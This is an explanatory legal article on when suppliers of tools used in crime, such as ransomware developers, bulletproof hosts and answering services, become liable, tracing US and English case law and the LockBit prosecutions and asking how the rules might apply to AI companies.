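# Upstream liability: how the law treats makers of criminal tools, and what that means for AI companies

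## Who supplies the tools of cybercrime, and the legal terms needed to judge them

Upstream liability is the legal responsibility of people and companies whose products or services someone else uses to commit a crime. Courts have long considered it in cases involving gun dealers, pharmacists and pawnbrokers. The issue comes up constantly in cybercrime because attackers usually depend on others. They rent servers, buy malicious software and often pay someone for access to the victim's network. An upstream supplier is anyone who provides such a tool or service. The law treats suppliers who write programs with no lawful use very differently from ordinary businesses whose services criminals also use. Companies that make AI models now face the same issue, since criminals use their products too.

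### The suppliers behind the Medibank attack

In 2022 an intruder used a stolen login to take customer data from Medibank, an Australian health insurer. Australia's privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), later took Medibank to court over its security. According to OAIC's *Medibank data breach*, a timeline of the regulator's allegations, an employee of an outside IT contractor saved his Medibank login in his personal browser profile at work, and the browser copied it to his own device. Malware on that device stole the login around 7 August. The login was for an administrator's account with access to most, if not all, of Medibank's systems, according to OAIC's *AIC v Medibank Private Limited concise statement*. The thief tested it on 12 August and began using it to access the systems around 23 August. By October the attacker had taken 9.7 million records,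 according to the Australian Government's *Cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyber attack*. The records included names, dates of birth, public health insurance numbers and medical information, and some of them appeared on the dark web.

The Australian government has publicly tied the Medibank break-in to Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian citizen it sanctioned in January 2024. According to iTnews' *Medibank link emerges in multi-country action against ZServers*, a former minister described him as a member of REvil, a Russian ransomware group. An international operation had knocked REvil offline in 2021, so it is unclear what, if anything, the group contributed to the break-in a year later. The Federal Court of Australia, summarising the attack in a related case, referred only to "one or more cyber criminals".

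The host is easier to identify. About a year after listing Ermakov, Australia imposed sanctions on the Russian company ZServers, its owner and four employees. According to the Australian Government's *Further cyber sanctions in response to Medibank Private cyberattack*, they provided the network infrastructure that the attackers used to store and release the stolen data.

The developer of the password-stealing malware remains unnamed, and the regulator blacked out the malware's name in the public version of its claim. Such programs are commercial products. The makers of LummaC2, a later example, sell it as a service. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1714* (2026) imposed sanctions on two men, one of whom traded as "Lummaseller", for developing and distributing it.

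No one has publicly identified a seller of access in the Medibank case either. The five days between the theft of the login and its first test would fit a sale, but they would fit a thief working through other stolen logins just as well. American prosecutors call someone who breaks in and then sells the access an initial access broker. One such broker, Aleksei Volkov, a Russian sentenced to 81 months in prison in March 2026, found weaknesses in company networks and sold access to ransomware gangs, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. He charged a flat fee or a percentage of the ransom, CyberScoop's *Russian national pleads guilty to breaking into networks for Yanluowang ransomware attacks* reported.

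Volkov's customers then encrypted the victims' files and demanded money to restore them. Software that does this is called ransomware, and its users often did not write it. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply the program and the systems for running it to criminals called affiliates, who carry out the attacks and usually hand over a share of the proceeds. SC Media reported, citing American officials, that an affiliate's laptop that Canadian police searched in 2022 was running the control interface for LockBit, a ransomware service, through an internet address leased from ZServers.

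### Four kinds of supplier, and why investigators pursue them

Four kinds of upstream supplier appear repeatedly in the cases. The first is the ransomware developer, who writes the encrypting software and typically runs the supporting services, such as the sites where victims negotiate and where gangs publish the data of those who refuse to pay.

A bulletproof host rents out servers, as thousands of respectable companies do, but attracts customers by promising to ignore or evade abuse complaints and police requests. The UK Government said that ZServers advertised itself to criminals as a bulletproof provider.

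An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Exploit brokers buy exploits from the people who find them and resell them. The most valuable are zero-day exploits, which use a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Volkov sold entry to particular companies, whereas an exploit may work against every machine that runs the flawed program. Exploit brokers also have different customers, many of them governments.

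A stalkerware maker sells software for secretly monitoring another person's phone or computer. Its typical customer is a jealous current or former partner rather than a gang member. The maker may advertise on an ordinary website and call the product a tool for worried parents.

Many other sellers offer smaller services alongside these four. In July 2026 the American government imposed sanctions on two of them on the same day. First VPN Service sold virtual private network (VPN) connections, which encrypt a user's traffic and hide where it comes from. Yegeniy Silayev sold "cryptors", which disguise malware as harmless files. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* concedes that VPNs have legitimate uses for privacy and security, and describes cryptors as built specifically to make malware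 stealthier. A cryptor's design is therefore evidence against its seller, but a VPN is a dual-use tool, a product with both lawful and criminal uses, so prosecutors and officials have to look at other evidence, such as how the company finds its customers. First VPN Service had advertised on criminal forums since 2014 and said there that it refused to cooperate with police.

Investigators pursue suppliers partly because one action can disrupt many criminals. Media Land, a bulletproof host in St Petersburg, had the notorious ransomware groups LockBit, Evil Corp and Black Basta among its customers, according to *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, from Britain's National Crime Agency. American prosecutors attribute 42 victims in 21 states and more than $62 million in losses to attackers who used Media Land's services. When Australia sanctioned ZServers, its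 defence minister said such action hits "hundreds of cybercriminals at once". The National Crime Agency also argues that these services lower the barrier to entry, because a would-be attacker who can rent everything needs little skill. None of the agencies' announcements gives the number of customers who simply moved to another host.

The other reason is that attackers are often out of reach. Russia has become a "safe haven" for them, according to the UK Government's *UK smashes Russian cybercrime networks responsible for attacks on UK businesses*. The owners of Media Land and ZServers are Russian too, but a supplier is easier to act against because it runs a business. It has to advertise, so investigators can find it, and it needs equipment in places with good connections. Media Land operated servers in Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. First VPN Service's administrator used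 false names to rent from companies that might otherwise have turned him away, and in May 2026 European police took down the service's website and other infrastructure. The argument therefore applies better to a supplier's machines than to its owners, although owners do sometimes travel, as Volkov did when Italian police arrested him in Rome.

### The act and the state of mind

Criminal liability generally requires a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a culpable state of mind (*mens rea*). *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers published by the American law and policy journal Just Security, starts from this distinction to work out who might be liable for crimes committed with generative AI. A supplier's act is usually easy to prove and often looks innocent, as when a company rents someone a server, so most of the argument is about the supplier's state of mind.

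Suppose Marta rents out vans, and a customer uses one to steal the contents of a warehouse. Marta handed over the keys and took the fee, and that act is the same whatever she was thinking at the time.

If she acted with purpose, she wanted the burglary to happen, perhaps because the customer had promised her a cut. A rough test is whether she would have been disappointed if he had changed his mind and gone home.

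Suppose a man tells a van owner that he plans to rob a warehouse, and she rents him the van anyway at the usual rate, not caring what he uses it for. She acted with knowledge because she was aware that the crime would happen, though that was not her reason for helping.

Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk. Nobody told Marta anything this time, but the customer paid cash, wanted the van from midnight to four and insisted on one without the company's name on the side. She also remembered that he had been to prison for burglary. It crossed her mind that he might be planning another burglary, but she gave him the keys anyway.

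Marta would be negligent if she had the same warning signs but was watching the football and never thought of the risk. She would be at fault because a reasonable person in her position would have noticed it. If she had seen the risk and carried on, she would be reckless.

The case is especially hard for courts if the customer starts to explain what the van is for and Marta stops him because she would rather not know. This is wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts that would make one's conduct criminal. Prosecutors can use it to establish the mental state that an offence requires. Otherwise a supplier could escape liability by not reading its mail. A related term is notice, which means a specific report to a supplier that a particular customer is abusing its service. If the police had phoned Marta that afternoon with the customer's name and plan, she could no longer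 claim that the possibility of a crime had never occurred to her.

The state of mind required depends on the offence. Most American criminal statutes require the person who commits the act to do so knowingly, meaning with awareness of the relevant facts but not necessarily of the law. For someone who helps with another person's crime, *Artificial Guilt?* describes a higher standard, under which prosecutors typically have to prove that the helper meant the crime to succeed. This makes the Marta who knew and did not care the difficult case, and a hosting company that keeps a customer after repeated complaints looks much like her.

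Recklessness matters more when prosecutors charge a company or person with its own offence rather than as an accomplice to someone else's. Indiana prosecutors tried this against Ford after a fire in the fuel tank of a Pinto car killed three people. They argued that executives knew of the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. In San Francisco, Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs despite repeated warnings and some thirty incidents of aggression, until they killed a neighbour. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, but the trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge. California's Supreme Court then held that the offence requires awareness of endangering another person's life. Knoller had been warned about those particular dogs. A software company that knows in a general way that some customers will misbehave is in a different position, though how different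 is disputed.

### Prosecution, lawsuit and sanction

A state can respond to a supplier in three main ways, each requiring a different kind of proof. Normally only public prosecutors bring criminal cases, and they must prove every element of the offence, including the defendant's state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt. If they succeed, the court can imprison people, fine them and confiscate their equipment. Volkov received a prison term and agreed to repay victims at least $9.1 million. However, a trial generally requires the defendant to be in the courtroom. A grand jury indicted Media Land's owner and two associates in December 2024, but when prosecutors unsealed the charges in July 2026, they were still describing the defendants' "overseas haven", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*.

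Victims can bring civil suits themselves, and so can some regulators. The claimant usually has to show only that the case is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of the evidence in the United States and the balance of probabilities in Britain and Australia. A defendant who loses has to pay compensation or a penalty, or obey an order to stop, but does not go to prison. Negligence is seldom a crime but is a common ground for civil claims, so a careless supplier has more to fear from a civil suit than from a prosecution. Claimants also need a defendant who can pay and whom a court can reach, which tends to steer lawsuits towards lawful businesses. For example, the OAIC's claim over the 2022 attack is against Medibank, the company the attacker stole from.

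Ministries and agencies impose administrative measures without a trial. The most important here is designation, in which a government puts a person or company on a sanctions list, freezes their assets and forbids others to deal with them. The test is looser than in either kind of court case. British ministers need reasonable grounds to suspect involvement. The American order behind the First VPN Service listing covers anyone who has "materially assisted" certain cyberattacks or provided goods or services in support of them, and its wording does not require purpose or even knowledge.

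Sanctions also expose third parties to penalties. In Australia, giving assets to ZServers, or using or dealing with its assets, is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The U.S. Treasury can impose civil penalties on a strict liability basis, meaning that it need not show that a person who broke its sanctions had a guilty state of mind. A listed supplier may therefore lose the banks, landlords and equipment rental companies it relies on without a court having found it guilty of anything. The Treasury says that its aim is to change behaviour rather than to punish, and a listed person can petition for removal.

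Governments combine these routes. The United States, Britain and Australia announced sanctions on Media Land in November 2025, while the American indictment was still sealed, and the European Union added its own in July 2026. Police can also seize a supplier's property with a judge's approval. In October 2026 the FBI took over the web domain of Virtualine, a host accused of serving customers including a forum that distributed intimate images without consent (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*).

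A firm might buy access to an AI model, put its own name on the product and sell it to people who use it for fraud or to make sexual images of others without their consent. The model's maker resembles a ransomware developer because it built the software used to do these things, but it also resembles a telephone company because it has a very large number of customers, most of them law-abiding. Should the law treat it like the developer, the telephone company, or neither?

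## When knowing about a customer's crime makes a supplier an accomplice

Suppose again that a van owner learns that her customer plans a robbery and rents to him anyway because she does not care. American prosecutors could charge her with conspiracy or with aiding and abetting. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and is itself a crime. Aiding and abetting means helping with someone else's crime in the state of mind the law requires, and it makes the helper as guilty as the person who commits it. For either charge, the usual American rule is that the supplier must have meant to further the crime, and knowing about it is not enough. Courts have argued for most of a century about what proves that intention. Some legislatures have avoided the argument by creating offences that require only knowledge or belief.

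### Sugar for distillers and morphine for a country doctor

In 1937 and 1938 bootleggers ran about twenty-two illegal stills within fifty miles of Utica, New York. Prohibition had ended, but distilling in violation of the revenue laws was still a federal crime. Joseph Falcone, a sugar dealer, bought 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar in about six months and sold them to three wholesale grocers, who supplied the distillers. Alberico, a partner in one of the grocery firms, also sold distillers the five-gallon cans they needed. Someone overheard him refuse credit to one of them, saying "I could not trust you, because your business is too risky." Nicholas Nole sold yeast through a company he had registered in a cousin's name. A jury convicted the three men, along with a brother of Falcone's and a brother of Nole's, of conspiring with the distillers.

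In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed the convictions. Judge Learned Hand considered whether someone who sells "goods, in themselves innocent" becomes a conspirator because he knows what the buyer will do with them. Courts had disagreed about this since Prohibition. Hand listed three federal appeals circuits that treated the seller's knowledge as enough, but concluded that a merchant does not join a crime merely by carrying on a normally lawful trade while knowing that others use the goods unlawfully. The obvious reply is that a man who sells a burglar his tools, knowing what they are for, helps the burglary as much as a partner would, however ordinary the sale.

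In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the result on narrower grounds. Prosecutors had charged the suppliers with joining a conspiracy among the distillers, but the evidence showed at most that the suppliers knew their goods would go into illegal stills. It did not show that they knew the distillers were working together, and nobody can join an agreement without knowing that it exists. The Court did not decide whether the suppliers were guilty of aiding and abetting the distilling itself, because prosecutors had not charged them with that.

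Three years later the Court heard a similar appeal from Direct Sales, a wholesaler in Buffalo that sold drugs by post to pharmacists and small-town doctors. One customer was John Tate, a doctor in Calhoun Falls, South Carolina, a community of about 2,000 people. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. Between November 1937 and January 1940 Tate bought 79,000 half-grain tablets, which he passed on to addicts and dealers.

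In 1936 the federal Bureau of Narcotics told Direct Sales that convicted doctors were buying from it. The country had more than 1,350 drug wholesalers, yet about 27 per cent of the 204 doctors convicted were Direct Sales customers. The company stopped listing morphine in lots of 5,000 tablets but went on offering 1,000 at a time at a discount. When Tate ordered 1,100 tablets on a single form, it sent him 1,000, told him to reorder the rest separately, and attached a red sticker suggesting that he think of his future needs and take advantage of the discounts. He ordered another 1,000 three days later.

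The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiring with Tate. It reasoned that anyone may buy sugar, but morphine was a restricted drug that could be transferred lawfully only between registered people on official order forms. The Court likened this to the difference between toy pistols or hunting rifles and machine guns. A sudden rise in someone's sugar orders is at most suspicious, but a similar rise in a village doctor's morphine orders is close to proof that he is selling it illegally. The restriction also helped show the company's intent. Discounts may persuade more people to eat sugar, but they don't create more patients who need morphine, so a firm that promotes bulk sales of morphine must be counting largely on illegal demand.

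Direct Sales argued that it had a valid order form for every sale and that what Tate did next was his own responsibility. The Court replied that, on that view, a wholesaler could sign a written contract to supply a doctor's illegal trade and remain innocent as long as the paperwork was in order. An agreement could be tacit, and it did not matter that nobody from the company had ever met Tate.

The company had also read *Falcone* as protecting any seller who merely knows of a buyer's illegal purpose, but the Court rejected that reading. In a footnote, however, it said that a long course of sales to a buyer whose purpose the seller knows may not amount to conspiracy if the seller does nothing to encourage the purchases. Direct Sales sold a dangerous product and also promoted it energetically, so its conviction does not settle whether a supplier who did only one of these would be guilty, such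 as a sugar dealer who sent discount offers to known distillers.

### Inferring intent from the way a supplier does business

A California court tried to turn these two decisions into a rule for any supplier. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service, and in 1965 police found that some of his customers were prostitutes. An undercover policewoman signed up, strongly hinting that she was a prostitute, and his office manager assured her that the service was safe. After his arrest, Lauria told police that he had only nine or ten prostitutes as customers, far fewer than a competitor. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he said. He also admitted knowing that one of them, Terry, was a prostitute, because he had been her customer. His knowledge was therefore not in dispute, and the prosecution argued that he must have intended to help because he knew and kept providing the service.

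The California Court of Appeal's *People v. Lauria*, decided in 1967, rejected this and described three circumstances in which a court may infer intent from knowledge. First, the supplier may have a stake in the crime, usually shown by an inflated price. The court cited an English landlord who charged a prostitute a grossly excessive rent for a room between nine in the evening and two in the morning. Second, the product may have no legitimate use, as with marked cards or a news wire that carried only the racing information illegal bookmakers needed. Third, the volume of sales may be disproportionate, either because one customer buys far more than any lawful business could need or because criminals account for a large share of the supplier's trade.

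Lauria's business had none of these features. He charged his usual rates, nurses and nightclub entertainers had legitimate reasons to use an answering service, and the prosecution offered no evidence of an unusual volume of business with prostitutes. The court upheld the dismissal of the charges. By contrast, according to the California Court of Appeal in *People v. Roy*, a companion case, Theresa Roy, who ran a different answering service, had put the same policewoman in touch with another woman for a profit-sharing arrangement. Advice or arrangements of that sort are direct evidence of intent, so a court that has them need not examine the supplier's prices.

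The volume test favours large suppliers. Ten prostitutes might be a noticeable share of a small answering service's customers but a negligible share of a telephone company's, even though both firms would be helping them equally. A court that looked only at proportions could convict the small firm and excuse the large one for the same conduct.

The *Lauria* court also limited its rule. Prostitution was a misdemeanour, and the judges thought that for serious crimes knowledge alone might be enough to show intent. Their examples were an operator who knows customers are using the service to extort ransom, distribute heroin or pass counterfeit money, and a petrol seller who knows the buyer is making firebombs. Ransomware is extortion, so the dismissal of the charges against Lauria would offer little protection to a host who knows that a tenant is running a ransomware operation. However, these remarks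 were not necessary to the decision, and the court expressly left open whether knowledge is enough for every felony.

Lauria admitted what he knew, but a supplier who deliberately avoids finding out can also be treated as knowing, under the doctrine of wilful blindness. Its leading American definition comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 Supreme Court patent case. A Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The Court treats a person as knowing a fact if he believes there is a high probability that it is true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A supplier who noticed warning signs and simply made no inquiries may be only reckless. Wilful blindness also doesn't prove intent, so where an offence requires intent as well as knowledge, prosecutors need other evidence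 of it, such as the supplier's prices or sales methods.

### Aiding and abetting

Prosecutors do not need to prove an agreement to convict someone of aiding and abetting, which makes the charge useful against suppliers who have never discussed anything with their customers. The leading modern decision concerns Justus Rosemond, who drove to a park with two others to sell a pound of marijuana. The buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and someone from the car fired at him. Witnesses disagreed about who the gunman was, so prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond had not fired, he had aided and abetted the offence of using a gun in a drug deal.

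In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an accomplice must take an affirmative act to further the offence and must intend to facilitate it. The act can be small and can concern only part of the crime, so Rosemond's help with the drug sale was enough even though he said he had done nothing to help with the gun. But his intent had to extend to the whole crime, including the gun, so he had to know about the gun early enough to do something about it, such as walk away. The trial judge had not made that clear to the jury, so the Supreme Court sent the case back.

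The Court rejected Rosemond's stricter test, under which an accomplice must positively want the gun there. It reasoned that someone who actively joins a criminal scheme with full knowledge of what it involves intends the scheme, whether he joins happily or reluctantly. For people who take an active part, knowledge is therefore nearly enough to prove intent. In a footnote, the justices declined to say whether this applies to someone who helps only incidentally, such as a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the weapon. The van owner who does not care is in the same position, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether she is an accomplice under federal criminal law.

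The requirement that a supplier know about the crime in advance affects sales and rentals differently. A shopkeeper who learns of a burglary the next day has already sold the crowbar, but a company that rents servers by the month keeps supplying them after it learns of a customer's crime, and it has another chance to withdraw at each renewal.

The intent element comes from another opinion by Learned Hand, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Peoni* (1938), in which he wrote that an accomplice must participate in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about." Peoni had sold counterfeit notes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey, and prosecutors charged Peoni as an accessory to Dorsey's possession. Hand thought that Peoni might have been Regno's accessory, but that his sale was only a step in the chain of causes leading to Dorsey's possession. A supplier whose product changes hands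 twice before anyone commits the crime is therefore harder to convict than one who deals with the criminal directly.

### Social media, guns and pirated music

Victims have tried to use similar theories in civil suits against large companies. The Supreme Court has ruled against them three times since 2023.

The earliest of these cases arose from a 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people. The family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American law that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance." They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and had done too little to remove it. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

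The Court accepted that the family had adequately alleged that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities, but it found no sign that they had consciously taken part in the attack. ISIS had used the services on the same terms as everybody else, and the recommendation software treated its videos like any others. The family mainly complained that the companies had failed to act, but could not identify any legal duty to cut off customers who used a communications service for illegal ends. Without such a duty, the Court required especially strong evidence of both assistance and a guilty state of mind. In general, the weaker the proof of one, the stronger the proof it requires of the other.

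A supplier can still be so deeply involved in a criminal enterprise that it is liable for everything the enterprise does. The Court's example was *Halberstam v. Welch*, a 1983 case about a woman who lived with a burglar and kept the accounts of his stolen goods. An appeals court held her liable for a killing he committed during a burglary, although she had not known of it. The law firm Akerman noted that Justice Jackson joined the *Taamneh* opinion on the understanding that it was "narrow in important respects."

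The US Supreme Court ruled 9–0 against Mexico in 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had alleged that seven American gun manufacturers aided and abetted dealers who sold guns illegally to traffickers. Showing this could have let it get around a federal statute that shields gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. The justices had "little doubt" that some illegal sales take place and that the manufacturers know it. But Mexico had not pointed to any particular criminal sale, and it did not claim that manufacturers treated crooked dealers any better than honest ones. The manufacturers sold to independent distributors, who sold to the dealers, and the complaint gave no good reason to think that the manufacturers knew which dealers were breaking the law. Justice Kagan wrote that a manufacturer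 is "not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to police, in a passage reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025).

Cox Communications, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, had much more specific information. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music publishers sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to pirate music. Cox's system of escalating warnings and suspensions could end in termination after 13 notices. In that period it cut off 32 subscribers for piracy and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox claimed that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified. A jury ordered it to pay $1 billion. An appeals court upheld one of Sony's two theories of liability but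 rejected the other, so it set aside that sum and sent the case back for a jury to decide a new amount.

On 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a service provider is contributorily liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways. The ruling removed the remaining basis for any award against Cox.

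The copyright owner can show inducement, meaning that the provider actively encouraged the infringement, as in *Grokster*, a 2005 case in which file-sharing companies had promoted their software as a tool for piracy. Or it can show that the provider tailored its service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony itself had benefited from that test in 1984, when film companies sued it over the Betamax video recorder. The Court found that people could lawfully record a programme to watch it later, so Sony was not liable for selling a machine that some buyers used to pirate films. Internet access plainly has lawful uses, and Cox had not encouraged anyone to pirate music, so the notices could not make it liable however many it received. According to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026), the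 majority seems to have rejected the standard that appeals courts had applied for over fifty years, which imposed liability on anyone who knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to these two routes. Earlier decisions had left room for other rules from judge-made common law, such as aiding and abetting. She also noted that Congress had offered internet providers protection from copyright suits if they adopted a policy of terminating repeat infringers. A provider that faces no liability has no reason to earn that protection. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could safely sell a connection to a man who explains that he needs one because a competitor cut him off for years of piracy.

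She would have asked whether Cox intended to aid the infringement, and she thought knowledge could sometimes prove that intent. Someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it can be liable even if he hoped for a different outcome. The notices Cox received identified a connection but not the person using it, so they did not give Cox that certainty about anyone. Some connections belonged to smaller regional providers with thousands of customers of their own, and she compared these providers to the distributors in the gun case. Her approach would therefore protect a supplier that sells through resellers and cannot see the end users, at least until someone tells it who they are. This matters for AI companies because many of their customers build products for others.

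### How far each rule reaches

These decisions interpret different statutes, so a rule that protects a supplier under one may not protect it under another. *Rosemond* reaches furthest in criminal law, because the aiding and abetting statute it interprets covers federal crimes generally. *Falcone* and *Direct Sales* interpret the general federal conspiracy statute. State courts apply their own criminal law and are free to disagree with all three. *Lauria* binds trial courts only in California, though judges in other states may find it persuasive.

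*Taamneh* formally decides only what a terrorism statute means. But the Court based its interpretation on common-law principles, which it later applied to a different statute in the gun manufacturers' case. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) predicted that courts would cite *Taamneh* widely in both criminal and civil cases. The decision does not control claims under a state's own negligence law, which does not depend on aiding and abetting. The result in the gun manufacturers' case likewise depends on a statute that applies only to the firearms trade.

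*Cox* is the easiest case to read too broadly. Its limit of two kinds of proof applies to copyright, where the Court said it was "loath to expand" liability beyond its precedents. Prosecutors who charge a hosting company with aiding and abetting fraud must prove intent, but *Cox* doesn't stop them from doing so with evidence of warnings, sales methods and volume, as they did against Direct Sales. Defendants in other fields will no doubt cite the decision anyway.

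### Where knowledge or belief is enough

Legislatures can punish knowing assistance without calling the supplier an accomplice. The *Lauria* judges suggested this, and noted that California already made it a misdemeanour to let an apartment knowing that it was used for prostitution. New York has a general offence, criminal facilitation, in article 115 of its Penal Law. The supplier must act "believing it probable that he is rendering aid" to a person who intends to commit a crime, provide the means or opportunity for it, and actually help that person commit a felony. He need not want the felony to happen or be certain that it will. The basic offence is a misdemeanour, but it becomes a felony if the supplier believes he is probably helping with one of the most serious crimes, such as murder, and does in fact help. A New York van owner who knew about the robbery and did not care would be guilty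 of facilitation once her customer had used the van to commit it.

English courts ruled on suppliers' liability long before Parliament legislated on it, and they reached different results. In *Rex v. Lomas*, which Hand discussed in *Peoni*, the court acquitted a man who had returned a burglar's own jimmy to him, knowing he would use it. In 1959 an English court upheld the conviction of a man named Bainbridge, who had supplied oxygen-cutting equipment for breaking into a bank.

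The Serious Crime Act 2007 now provides three offences for people who do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime. Under section 44, the defendant must intend "to encourage or assist its commission," and foreseeing that his act would help does not in itself amount to intent. Section 45 instead requires him to believe "that the offence will be committed" and that his act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers someone whose help could serve several different crimes. He must believe "that one or more of those offences will be committed," though he need not have a belief about which, and that his act will encourage or assist at least one of them. A supplier who merely suspects that some customers might be criminals does not have the belief that sections 45 and 46 require.

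All three offences apply even if nobody goes on to commit the crime, whereas in New York the help must have contributed to a felony. Section 46 is particularly well suited to prosecuting a supplier with many criminal customers. Prosecutors used it against Omar Sadique, whose business distributed chemicals that drug dealers mix into their products, and the Court of Appeal upheld this use in 2013. The chemicals, like Falcone's sugar, had lawful uses. Under section 50, a person charged under any of the three sections has a defence if he proves that he acted reasonably in the circumstances he knew of. Courts weigh the seriousness of the expected crime and the purpose he claims to have had.

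## Ransomware developers who take a share of the ransom

Louis Lauria avoided trial partly because he charged prostitutes the same rates as his other customers and so had no stake in their trade. Ransomware developers usually take a percentage of every ransom, and their software has no lawful use. American prosecutors therefore treat them as partners in the extortion, even if they never entered a victim's network.

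### How LockBit worked

LockBit appeared around January 2020 and was at times the most active ransomware group in the world. Its affiliates attacked more than 2,500 victims in about 120 countries, and the victims paid at least $500 million. In *Superseding Criminal Complaint* (2024), FBI agent Jacob Walker described how the group operated, drawing on victims' reports, records police seized, and an undercover operation in which investigators got into LockBit's control panel and made a working copy of the ransomware.

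LockBit's developers advertised for affiliates on criminal forums and on their own site. In June 2021 they wrote that an affiliate needed only to get into the victim's main server, "while LockBit 2.0 will do all the rest." They vetted applicants, and investigators had to deceive them to get in. Jon DiMaggio, a security researcher, posed as a young man looking for work with LockBit. The gang turned him down but let him stay in its chat, according to El Español's *Dos años infiltrado en el mayor grupo de ransomware* (2026).

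A new LockBit affiliate received a password and his own address on Tor, a network that hides where a website is hosted and who visits it. The address led to the control panel, where a program called the builder generated a copy of the ransomware for a particular victim. He could choose a Windows or Linux version and settings such as printing the ransom note on every printer in the building. A separate tool, StealBit, helped him copy the victim's files.

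The affiliate broke into the victim's network, perhaps by buying a stolen login or sending a deceptive email. He might then spend weeks exploring it before he launched the ransomware. The ransom note directed the victim to a chat page in the developers' system, where the affiliate negotiated. Meanwhile, the developers' leak site might show the victim's name beside a countdown, and it usually published the data of victims who refused to pay. Those who paid received a decryption key and a promise that LockBit would delete the stolen data, but LockBit often kept the data.

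On 19 March 2023 an affiliate attacked a New Jersey business that Walker calls Victim-8. Five days later, after negotiating, the company paid about $1.49 million in two payments. It sent about 11 bitcoin, then worth $308,718, to one address and about 42 bitcoin, worth $1,178,740, to another. LockBit's rule gave the developers 20 per cent and the affiliate 80 per cent, which on a ransom of 53 bitcoin comes to 10.6 and 42.4. The payments match the rule, allowing for rounding, so the company in effect paid the developers and the affiliate their shares separately.

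Other victims paid the whole ransom to one address and left LockBit to divide it. A business in Utah paid about 18.9 bitcoin in November 2021, and roughly a fifth of it reached the developers the same day. Not every payment followed these patterns, though, as another New Jersey company made two equal payments of about 148 bitcoin.

### The 2024 takedown

LockBit's developers ran everything centrally, which left the group exposed. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, working with the FBI and other police forces, took control of its servers and websites. The police obtained records of affiliates' victims, ransom payments and bitcoin addresses. They also found data belonging to victims who had paid to have it deleted. Investigators developed a decryption method that might help hundreds of victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with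 Developing and Operating Lockbit Ransomware*. Prosecutors allege that LockBit's leader then contacted the police and offered his services in exchange for his competitors' identities.

LockBit attacks soon resumed. On 11 May 2024 someone used the group's ransomware against a school district in New Jersey, and in August American investigators could still log in to a working control panel. But Walker wrote in September that the group had far fewer victims than before and a damaged reputation, and that it had padded its leak site with old and invented attacks. In December The Hacker News (2024) reported that the group planned to release a new version, LockBit 4.0, in February 2025. The police had the group's servers, but most of the people they had charged were still free.

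### Charging people who never broke in

In May 2024 a grand jury indicted the alleged leader, a Russian named Dmitry Khoroshev, on 26 counts: one of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and extortion, one of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and eight each of intentionally damaging a computer, extortion over stolen information and extortion over the damage. The charges carry a combined maximum of 185 years in prison. Prosecutors allege that he personally received at least $100 million, which matches a 20 per cent share of $500 million in ransoms. Walker's complaint gives his receipts as $500 million, apparently a mistake for the total of all ransoms. Khoroshev was still a fugitive when Walker swore the complaint.

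That complaint charged Rostislav Panev, a programmer with Russian and Israeli nationality, with 41 counts, made up of the same two conspiracies and three further offences for each of thirteen victims. The counts for each victim also cite the federal aiding and abetting statute, which allows prosecutors to charge Panev over attacks that affiliates carried out.

According to Walker, wire fraud applies to LockBit's extortion because an affiliate cannot get into a network and stay there without deceiving someone, for example by using a stolen login to pose as an employee, and everyone in LockBit knows this. Two affiliates, Mikhail Vasiliev and Ruslan Astamirov, acknowledged this under oath when they pleaded guilty. The charge carries up to 20 years in prison.

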